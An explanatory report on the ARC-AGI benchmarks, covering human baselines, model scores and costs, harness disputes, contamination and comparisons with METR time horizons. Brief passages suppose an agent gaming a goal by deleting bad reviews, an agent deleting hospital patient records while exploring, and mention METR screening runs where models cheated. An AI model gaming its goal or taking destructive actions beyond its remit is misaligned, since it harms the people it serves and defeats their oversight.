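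A puzzle stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts each, the same limit that applies to machines. If a puzzle had more than one test grid, solving one was enough. ARC Prize reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. It found no clear relationship between people's results and their jobs, or their experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles.

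ARC Prize's launch table lists two human scores, 60% for the average participant and 100% for a "human panel". The public leaderboard compares AI systems with the 100% score.

The 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 follows from how the puzzles were selected, because ARC Prize dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. Critics object that no individual is known to have scored 100%. The equivalent figure for ARC-AGI-1 is 98%, the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. Comparing the two figures makes ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people, although its designers made it harder.

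Luck also helped some puzzles meet the rule. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle, and nine people try it. The probability that at least two of them succeed is:

```
1 − (8/9)^9 − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)^8  ≈  0.26
```

About a quarter of the puzzles that eight out of nine people fail would stay in the benchmark and count towards the 100%. The paper's chart of how many people solved each puzzle suggests that the average person would score only a little over 50% on the semi-private set.

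But the averages probably understate what people can do. The researchers counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible in 90 minutes also had a reason to skip the hard puzzles. Someone with plenty of time and a reason to persist might do much better than 60%.

Arbitrary choices between equally good answers can't decide many of the puzzles, because AI systems have scored over 90%. Some critics had earlier suspected that many puzzles had two or three such answers, which would keep even an ideal solver well below 100%. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, which is one reason it allows a second attempt.

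The 100% figure shows that people can solve the puzzles. It is a poor standard for judging whether an AI system has overtaken people, because the panel gets credit for a puzzle whenever two of its nine or ten members solve it. A fair comparison for the panel would be nine or ten different models scored the same way. A single model is better compared with a single person, who scores around 50% or 60% under the study's conditions.

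### Scores and costs in 2025

The table below shows the scores from the first year. The March figures come from ARC Prize's launch announcement, and those for NVARC and Gemini 3 Pro come from Chollet and colleagues. ARC Prize reported the Claude result in its review of the year. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, and for the company Poetiq. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) gives Poetiq's later result with GPT-5.2. ARC Prize's cost per task is the cost per puzzle attempted. The last column divides it by the score to give the cost per puzzle solved.

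| Date | System | Set | Score | Cost per task | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | semi-private | 0.0% | $0.29 | none solved |
| March 2025 | o3-mini (high) | semi-private | 0.0% | $0.41 | none solved |
| November 2025 | NVARC | private | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | semi-private | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
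| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | semi-private | 45% | $77.16 | $171 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | semi-private | 54% | $30.57 | $57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (highest setting) | semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | public | 75% | under $8 | under $11 |

Plain language models, which answer without a chain of thought, scored 0% when ARC-AGI-2 launched. The ARChitects' winning solver from 2024 scored 53.5% on the first version of the benchmark and about 3% on the second. Two months after the launch, no system had scored above 3%, and *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as noise. The high setting of o3-mini scored 0.0% in ARC Prize's March table and 3.0% in its May table, a difference of about four puzzles.

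NVARC, which trained a small model on each puzzle before answering, solved far more puzzles per dollar than any commercial model in the table. But its cost of $0.20 per puzzle mostly reflects the contest rules. Each entry received about $50 worth of computer time for 240 puzzles, or about 21 cents per puzzle, so any entry that used its full allowance would have cost about the same. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the $50 as a budget for 120 puzzles, which would double the allowance to about 42 cents per puzzle.

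### Refinement loops and Poetiq

Chollet and colleagues regard refinement loops like Berman's, which repeatedly test and revise an answer, as the central development of 2025. They also count test-time training as refinement, though it improves a network's weights rather than a written program.

Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro without changing the model. The score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $30.57. On a set of 120 tasks, that is about 28 more solved for an extra $3,570, or roughly $130 for each additional task solved. The loop still scored higher and cost less per task than Deep Think. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

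Reasoning models also refine their answers within a chain of thought. While working on one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution might not satisfy all the constraints and that it needed to look at the boxes again. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to catch such mistakes, but much of it can be unnecessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

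Within weeks of Poetiq's result, GPT-5.2 scored nearly as high without any added software, at a sixteenth of the price. ARC Prize had predicted that AI companies would eventually build refinement techniques like Poetiq's into their own products. Poetiq then adapted its prompts and code to GPT-5.2 and reported 75% on the public set. Models may have seen that set's puzzles in training, so the score is not directly comparable with the semi-private scores.

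ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a general-purpose model, working on its own, scored 90.4% on the semi-private set at its highest setting.

### The 2026 competition

Contest entries improved even faster. ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. All the winning solutions are open source and run without an internet connection.

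Frieder's system, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, combines program search with a refinement loop. It runs several copies of a language model as independent coding agents, each of which writes a program for the puzzle and tests it in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

The language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters, which is far too many for the contest's four modest graphics processors. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks and stored the rest with only three bits per weight. He then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. For one entry, he also used reinforcement learning on records of the agents at work.

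Frieder's system had the same hardware and the same twelve hours as the 2025 entries. If the other entries did too, and ARC Prize still prices computer time the same way, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% while the cost per task stayed at about 20 cents.

A year earlier, Chollet and colleagues had judged that reaching 85% was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas. If efficiency means cost per task, they were too pessimistic. They could reply that the contest systems had become cheaper to run without becoming better learners, because their models had received far more training beforehand. Cost per task doesn't include that training, so it can't settle the question.

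Much smaller models also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

### Cost per task as a measure of efficiency

ARC Prize argues for reporting cost because a high score alone does not prove that a system found its answers intelligently. A program with unlimited time could eventually solve every ARC puzzle by brute force, so some measure of effort is also needed. ARC Prize chose money because it is the easiest measure to compare between people, who work by the hour, and models, which use tokens.

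Another advantage of measuring efficiency in money is that the figure can cover everything a system does to reach an answer, including failed attempts, votes between candidate answers and calls to a second model. Poetiq's loop would look much more efficient if ARC Prize counted only the reasoning behind the final answer.

The human cost per puzzle is a rough estimate. ARC Prize puts it at $17, but at most $5 of that was the reward for a solution, and the rest paid people to turn up. ARC Prize believes people would do the work for $2 to $5 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle, which is far less than $17 but only slightly less than $2.

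ARC Prize also lists the same $17 for the average person and for the panel that scored 100%, although a panel needs several people for every puzzle. With attendance fees in the middle of the range and $5 for each correct grid, the 515 sessions would have cost about $110,000, or roughly $77 for each of the 1,417 puzzles tested.

A model's cost per task depends on what a company decides to charge. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 33.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 33.0%, but Flash cost $0.037 per puzzle and Pro cost $0.569, about 15 times as much. A company can also cut its prices without changing its model. When a model has no price yet, ARC Prize sometimes has to use another model's price, as it did for o3.

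A more basic objection is that cost per task does not measure learning, because the price of an answer leaves out the priors and experience that are part of Chollet's formula. NVARC's figure of 20 cents per puzzle did not include the cost of originally training its language model or of running the large models that generated its practice puzzles. A commercial price may cover some of the cost of training, but it does not show how much training the model had.

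Cost per task also leaves out the work of building knowledge into a solver by hand. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, with help from hand-made detectors for patterns involving core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. That figure excludes the designers' time, although they supplied much of the solver's knowledge about grids. The result also suggests that a well-guided search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

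The cost of a result is more informative about learning when it includes all of a system's training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and the 67 cents covered the entire run. The network learned from the public training puzzles and the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles, without a pretrained language model or large amounts of synthetic data. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the semi-private sets, but Vakde's result is better evidence of learning from little data because the network was trained from scratch on so few puzzles.

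The human cost per task is based on wages, so it also leaves out earlier learning. The people in the study had spent decades looking at objects, counting things and solving problems before they took the test. Cost per task compares the price of an answer from an educated adult with the price of one from a trained model. This comparison would be useful to an employer choosing between them, but it does not show which of them learned more efficiently.

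Cost also affects misuse, because few people will be able to use a model for a harmful task if doing so is very expensive. The ARC results suggest that this protection may be short-lived, since the cost of scoring just above 50% fell from about $31 per puzzle to under $2 within weeks. However, these prices apply only to grid puzzles, so nobody can use them to work out what it would cost to have a model break into a computer network.

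### Contamination and knowledge

Some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2 may come from training on ARC itself. Chollet and colleagues concluded that Gemini 3 Deep Think's training data must have contained a lot of ARC material, because the model used ARC's colour code unprompted.

The colour code is public, so the model could have learned it without seeing any hidden puzzles. More than a thousand puzzles are also public, and models can learn from them. Chollet and colleagues think this has raised scores on the first two versions, but they cannot tell by how much, or whether the companies did it on purpose.

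Matching the public and hidden puzzle sets in ARC-AGI-2 makes their scores comparable, but it may also have made contamination worse, because it makes the public puzzles better practice for the hidden ones. Such practice helps more if a solver can reason well enough to adapt what it has learned.

Contest entries could also be contaminated in this way. ARC Prize has never sent the private puzzles to an AI company, so Chen's 91.25% probably does not depend on leaked answers. But contestants are free to train on the public puzzles and generate more like them.

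Chollet and colleagues connect contamination to a broader claim that the performance of reasoning models is tied to their knowledge. They argue that current methods can reliably automate a type of task if the model's training covered the subject well and there is a way to check whether an answer is right. They point to AI systems that in 2025 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a leading university programming contest. They argue that people, by contrast, can reason well about things they know much less about.

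This is hard to test, because Chollet and colleagues give no way to measure how well a model's training covers a subject other than the model's performance on it. If the model fails, they can say its training covered too little of the subject. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in the amount of ARC-like material, then compare their scores on hidden puzzles.

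When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC-AGI-1 had been public for more than five years, and models such as o3-mini had probably seen many of its puzzles. They still scored almost nothing on the new puzzles, which had the same format but more complicated rules. Familiarity with the format was evidently not enough, so at least some of the later gains must have come from better reasoning, or from practice on the harder puzzles once they were public.

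Chollet and colleagues also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Less than a year later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Faisal, ARC Prize regards results like this as exhaustive work on problems somebody has already formalised. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. The proof satisfies both conditions, since mathematics has a vast published literature and a computer can check a formal proof. But conditions that allow for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are much less restrictive than they seemed in 2025.

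Some dangerous tasks also meet these conditions. Much has been published about software flaws, and attacks are often easy to test. Pathogen design also has a large scientific literature, but checking the results requires slow and difficult laboratory work. If Chollet and colleagues are right, a model's skill at either task depends on what its training covered, and practice on coloured grids would add little. A model that had never seen an ARC puzzle might score badly on the benchmark and still be very good at hacking.

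## ARC-AGI-3 and goals the solver must infer

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win by playing. The best scores rose from about 0.5% to nearly 100% in less than six months, partly because the software around the models changed.

### From puzzles to games

A static puzzle shows the solver all the evidence at the start. If the solver can't tell whether a rule depends on a shape's colour or its size, it can't request another example to find out. Nothing it does changes what it sees next, so it never has to explore or plan a series of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as measuring "passive fluid intelligence".

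ARC Prize tested the new format in a contest in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning entry, StochasticGoose by Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%, by mapping the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. Both entries explored as widely as they could so that they might win by chance.

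Lucky wins are rare in the full version because, apart from the easy opening levels, ARC Prize accepted only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most five keys, an undo action and clicks on a cell, and nothing happens between their turns. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

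ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. ARC Prize made the public games easier than the hidden ones and different from them, so that developers would gain less by practising on the public set.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them had completed, and on this basis its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave people a score of 100%. As with ARC-AGI-2, that figure describes the group as a whole. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

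### One game, from first move to win

The following invented game is much smaller than a real one. The player sees the first grid and has four unlabelled keys.

```
Start         After 6       After 7       After 10

0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 9     0 0 0 2 9     0 2 0 0 9     0 0 0 0 9
0 0 0 4 0     0 0 0 4 0     0 0 0 4 0     0 0 0 9 0
```

1. **Actions 1 to 4.** The solver presses each key once. The 2 moves up, down, left and right, and ends where it began. The solver now knows what it controls.
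2. **Actions 5 and 6.** Two other things are on the screen, a 4 and a 9. The solver guesses that it should reach the 9 and moves right twice.
3. **Action 7.** It moves onto the 9 and finds itself back at the start. The guess was wrong or incomplete.
4. **Actions 8 to 10.** It goes down and then right twice, onto the 4. Its own colour changes from 2 to 9.
5. **Actions 11 and 12.** Perhaps the colours have to match. The solver moves up, then right onto the 9, and the next level appears.

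Someone who already knew the rules could have finished in five actions. The solver used the other seven to learn the controls and test a wrong idea about the goal.

The second level might have two targets of different colours, so the solver has to change colour twice. A solver that remembers the first level can start planning immediately, but one that doesn't must press all the keys again. The game ends when the solver finishes the last level.

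A real game requires keeping track of much more. One called tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize reports an experiment in which a harness called PRO-LONG let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. The model first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what appeared on the screen.

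### Counting actions

ARC Prize measures efficiency by the number of actions a solver takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking and using tools inside the model cost nothing. For each level, the formula is:

```
level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

h = actions in the human baseline
a = actions the solver took
```

ARC Prize sets *h* to the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level. With an even number of people, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. If *h* is 9 for the invented level, the solver that took 12 actions scores (9/12)², or 56%.

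Squaring makes wasted actions expensive, since a solver that takes twice as many as the baseline gets 25% rather than half marks. ARC Prize stops a run after about five times the human number, so the lowest possible score for finishing a level is about 4%. The 1.15 limits the credit for beating people, in case a solver finds a freak shortcut. (ARC Prize's explanation caps a level at 115%, though the printed formula squares the limit and would allow 132%.)

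Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15:

| Level | Human baseline | Solver's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 56% | 1/15 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 25 | did not finish | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | 30 | did not reach | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
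| Game | | | | | 22.1% |

The game score also cannot exceed the combined weight of the finished levels, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. In March 2026 the leading models scored below that.

### The scores in 2026

The table separates scores on ARC Prize's own harness from scores on a provider adapter, which uses the memory features a company built for its model. The March scores come from the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize also published the July and September scores. Most of the December figures come from Faisal.

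| Reported | Model | ARC Prize's harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok-4.20 (xAI) | 0.10% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.20% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.40% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
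| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2 and lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't name the harness, but its figures for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so the Fable 5.2 figure is probably an adapter score too. Faisal's article is the only source for the December scores on ARC Prize's own harness.

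Some of the improvement could come from practice on similar games. Anthropic had not explained the jump to 30%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible reason. The article also reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from direct preparation for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

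Scores in the open competition also rose quickly. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, up from its 12.58% in the preview. Frieder, whose system reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard, replaced undirected exploration with a language model that tests specific ideas about the rules in short runs of actions. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. It doesn't train on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in those files or in the model's current context.

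### How the early models failed

The models that followed the March group did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the testers reviewed 160 replays and read the models' reasoning beside each action. The errors fell into recurring patterns, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, so occasional slips don't fully explain the low scores.

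In its technical report, ARC Prize had already attributed the models' failures to poor exploration, failure to revise hypotheses and weak planning under uncertainty. It ruled out an inability to read the screen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let it search its history with code. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's developers had worked on only a few public games, and their strategies did not carry over to every new one.

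OpenAI's staff later looked at some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the model spent a long time on every action and made little progress. They concluded that the harness caused much of the problem.

### Why memory made such a difference

ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had only its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. In the invented game, its record might show that it had moved right three times and returned to the start, but it would have to work out again what that meant.

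The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One full screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. A model on a long level would no longer see the experiments from which it had learned the rules.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next, so the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. When the conversation grew too long, OpenAI's version replaced the older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

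ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in September and found the same effect. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
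| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. The lowest score was 34 points above the best on the standard harness, and every run cost less than its counterpart. The bottom row is surprising because a model set to do no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve. Its score rose by more than 60 points, so compaction or some other feature of the adapter probably accounts for part of the gain. ARC Prize did not test the features separately.

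At its maximum setting with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. People still cost less, at about $13 per game attempted before bonuses, compared with about $340 for the 99.9% run.

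### Which score to use

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a fair way to compare different companies' models. Every model gets the same interface and all the information it needs, and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. It also worries about harnesses that contain human strategies for the benchmark, since a high score would then partly measure the programmers' intelligence.

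OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. Removing that reasoning tests the models under conditions users rarely encounter. Any paying developer can use the two settings, which contain nothing about ARC.

Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings that all customers can use. ARC Prize now reports both scores. In September, the disagreement resurfaced over what the higher score meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to claim that artificial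 general intelligence had arrived.

The adapter score is the better guide to what a system can do in practice and the fairer comparison with people, who remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. But the standard harness measures a useful skill, knowing what will matter later and writing it down. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points on the standard harness and trails it slightly with an adapter, so the models seem to differ in how well they keep notes.

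The dispute also matters for safety testing. A tester who ran GPT-5.6 Sol only on the July harness would have concluded that it could barely learn an unfamiliar game, yet anyone with access to OpenAI's API could have nearly tripled its public score by changing two settings. If a hacking test had the same problem, testers would underestimate the danger.

### Inferring a goal and having one

ARC Prize says the games test four abilities: exploration, modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting, and planning and execution. In its technical report, it calls goal-setting a cornerstone of autonomy and says the agent must decide what to aim for "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

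The designer has already decided what ends each level, and the solver has to find out what that is, which is more limited than choosing its own goals. In the invented game, the solver discovered that it had to reach the 9 in a matching colour. If it had chosen to collect 4s instead, it would have scored zero. The standard prompt also supplied the goal of winning.

A solver can work out a goal without sharing it, just as the child understands what the cartoon fox wants. If a user asked a model that understood the invented game not to win, it could stay off the 9 forever while understanding the win condition just as well.

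By September, ARC Prize was describing goal-setting more modestly, as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards". Faisal reports that the organisers call the skill "goal acquisition" in their account of the 2026 results. Both descriptions fit the games better than "intrinsic drive" does. Among the early entries, the closest thing to such a drive was a bias that StochasticGoose's programmers had built into it, towards actions that changed the picture.

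Inferring goals could still make a system more dangerous, because people would not have to spell out what they wanted. Told only to win, GPT-6 Astra worked out what winning meant in dozens of games and chose its own intermediate steps. A similar system could cause harm, even with no goals of its own, if someone gave it an equally vague instruction, such as to make a company's website unavailable, and left it to work out how.

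An agent could also infer the wrong goal. If a shop owner told it to improve customer ratings, it might conclude that deleting bad reviews counted as success. ARC-AGI-3 quickly corrects this kind of mistake, because the model can see which level it is on and a wrong idea about winning doesn't advance the game. But the shop's ratings would go up whether or not the agent had understood what the owner wanted.

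### Evidence of autonomy

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of autonomy than ARC-AGI-2, which requires only a finished grid. To win an ARC-AGI-3 game without a person directing it, a system has to keep track of what it has learned over many actions, notice when a prediction fails and try something else. GPT-6 Astra was still writing orderly notes about its position and plans at frame 708 of one game.

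The scores support this distinction, since models that solve most of ARC-AGI-2's hard static puzzles still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3's games. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% and 2.55%. GPT-5.6 improved with OpenAI's settings, which suggests that part of the gap came from a lack of memory that developers could fix without training a new model.

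The games are still much simpler than most work. ARC Prize acknowledges that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that every game has a definite point at which the player has won. A person can usually finish one in minutes. No other player changes the situation while the model is thinking, and the goal stays the same throughout. A system that ran a business for a month would have to deal with unpredictable results, other people's actions and changing goals, and would often not know whether it was succeeding.

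Mistakes in the games also have no consequences outside them. Players can often undo a move, and they can restart a level. ARC Prize argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, because a player who acts less often meets fewer hazards. But the formula counts any experiment as one action, however badly it turns out. Pressing an unknown key is often the best way to learn a game, but on a hospital's computers it could delete patient records.

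## Do ARC gains track autonomy and dangerous skills?

Newer general-purpose models score higher on ARC, complete longer tasks without help, and are better at hacking. These abilities would have improved together even if they were unrelated, because AI companies have improved their models at almost everything. Among models released within a few months of each other, the link between ARC scores and the other two abilities is much weaker.

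### Reasons to expect a link, and to doubt it

Long unsupervised tasks keep producing problems nobody foresaw. When an AI agent repairs a large program, for example, each fix may expose another fault, and the agent has to work out what is happening from a few clues, much as a solver does with an unfamiliar puzzle. If ARC measures this ability, models with higher scores should get further before they need help.

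The timing of the gains fits this idea. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved on ARC and programming tests at the same time, although coloured grids and software have little in common. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 came with a new generation of models that were also better at operating computers.

On the other hand, developers can raise a model's ARC score without improving its other abilities. Greenblatt's software raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% without changing the model. ARC also deliberately leaves out specialist knowledge, but attacking a hospital's network requires a lot of it, such as how the machines communicate and which mistakes administrators tend to make. A model with enough of this knowledge might succeed without being very adaptable.

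### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how much AI models can do by themselves. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

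1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model tools and a harness, adjusts the set-up on a small group of tasks, then runs the model six times on each of the others.
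4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct their scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve can be written as follows:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

t = time a human expert needs
h = the model's 50% time horizon
b = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1. Its chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

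A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

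The professionals also started each task without background knowledge of the project. METR's two-hour tasks therefore represent what a new employee could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced colleague could do.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. As models began to solve most of the long tasks, the estimates became very imprecise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

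METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

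Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

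### Horizons and ARC scores together

The table shows models that have both a time horizon and an ARC score. The horizons of the first four come from METR's January 2026 report and predate a correction METR made to its measurements in March. Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and Faisal that of GPT-6 Astra. The ARC scores come from ARC Prize, and those on ARC-AGI-3 use its standard harness.

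| Model | 50% time horizon (confidence interval) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes (2 to 8) | close to 0% | | |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes (3 to 10) | 5% | | |
| o3, as released | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | 60.8% | 6.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | 80% | 37.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | over 90% | | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |

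All six models have ARC-AGI-1 scores. From lowest to highest, the order is GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1))

d = difference between a model's two ranks
n = number of models
```

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The six models rank in the same order by time horizon as by ARC-AGI-1 score, so every rank difference *d* is zero and the correlation is 1.

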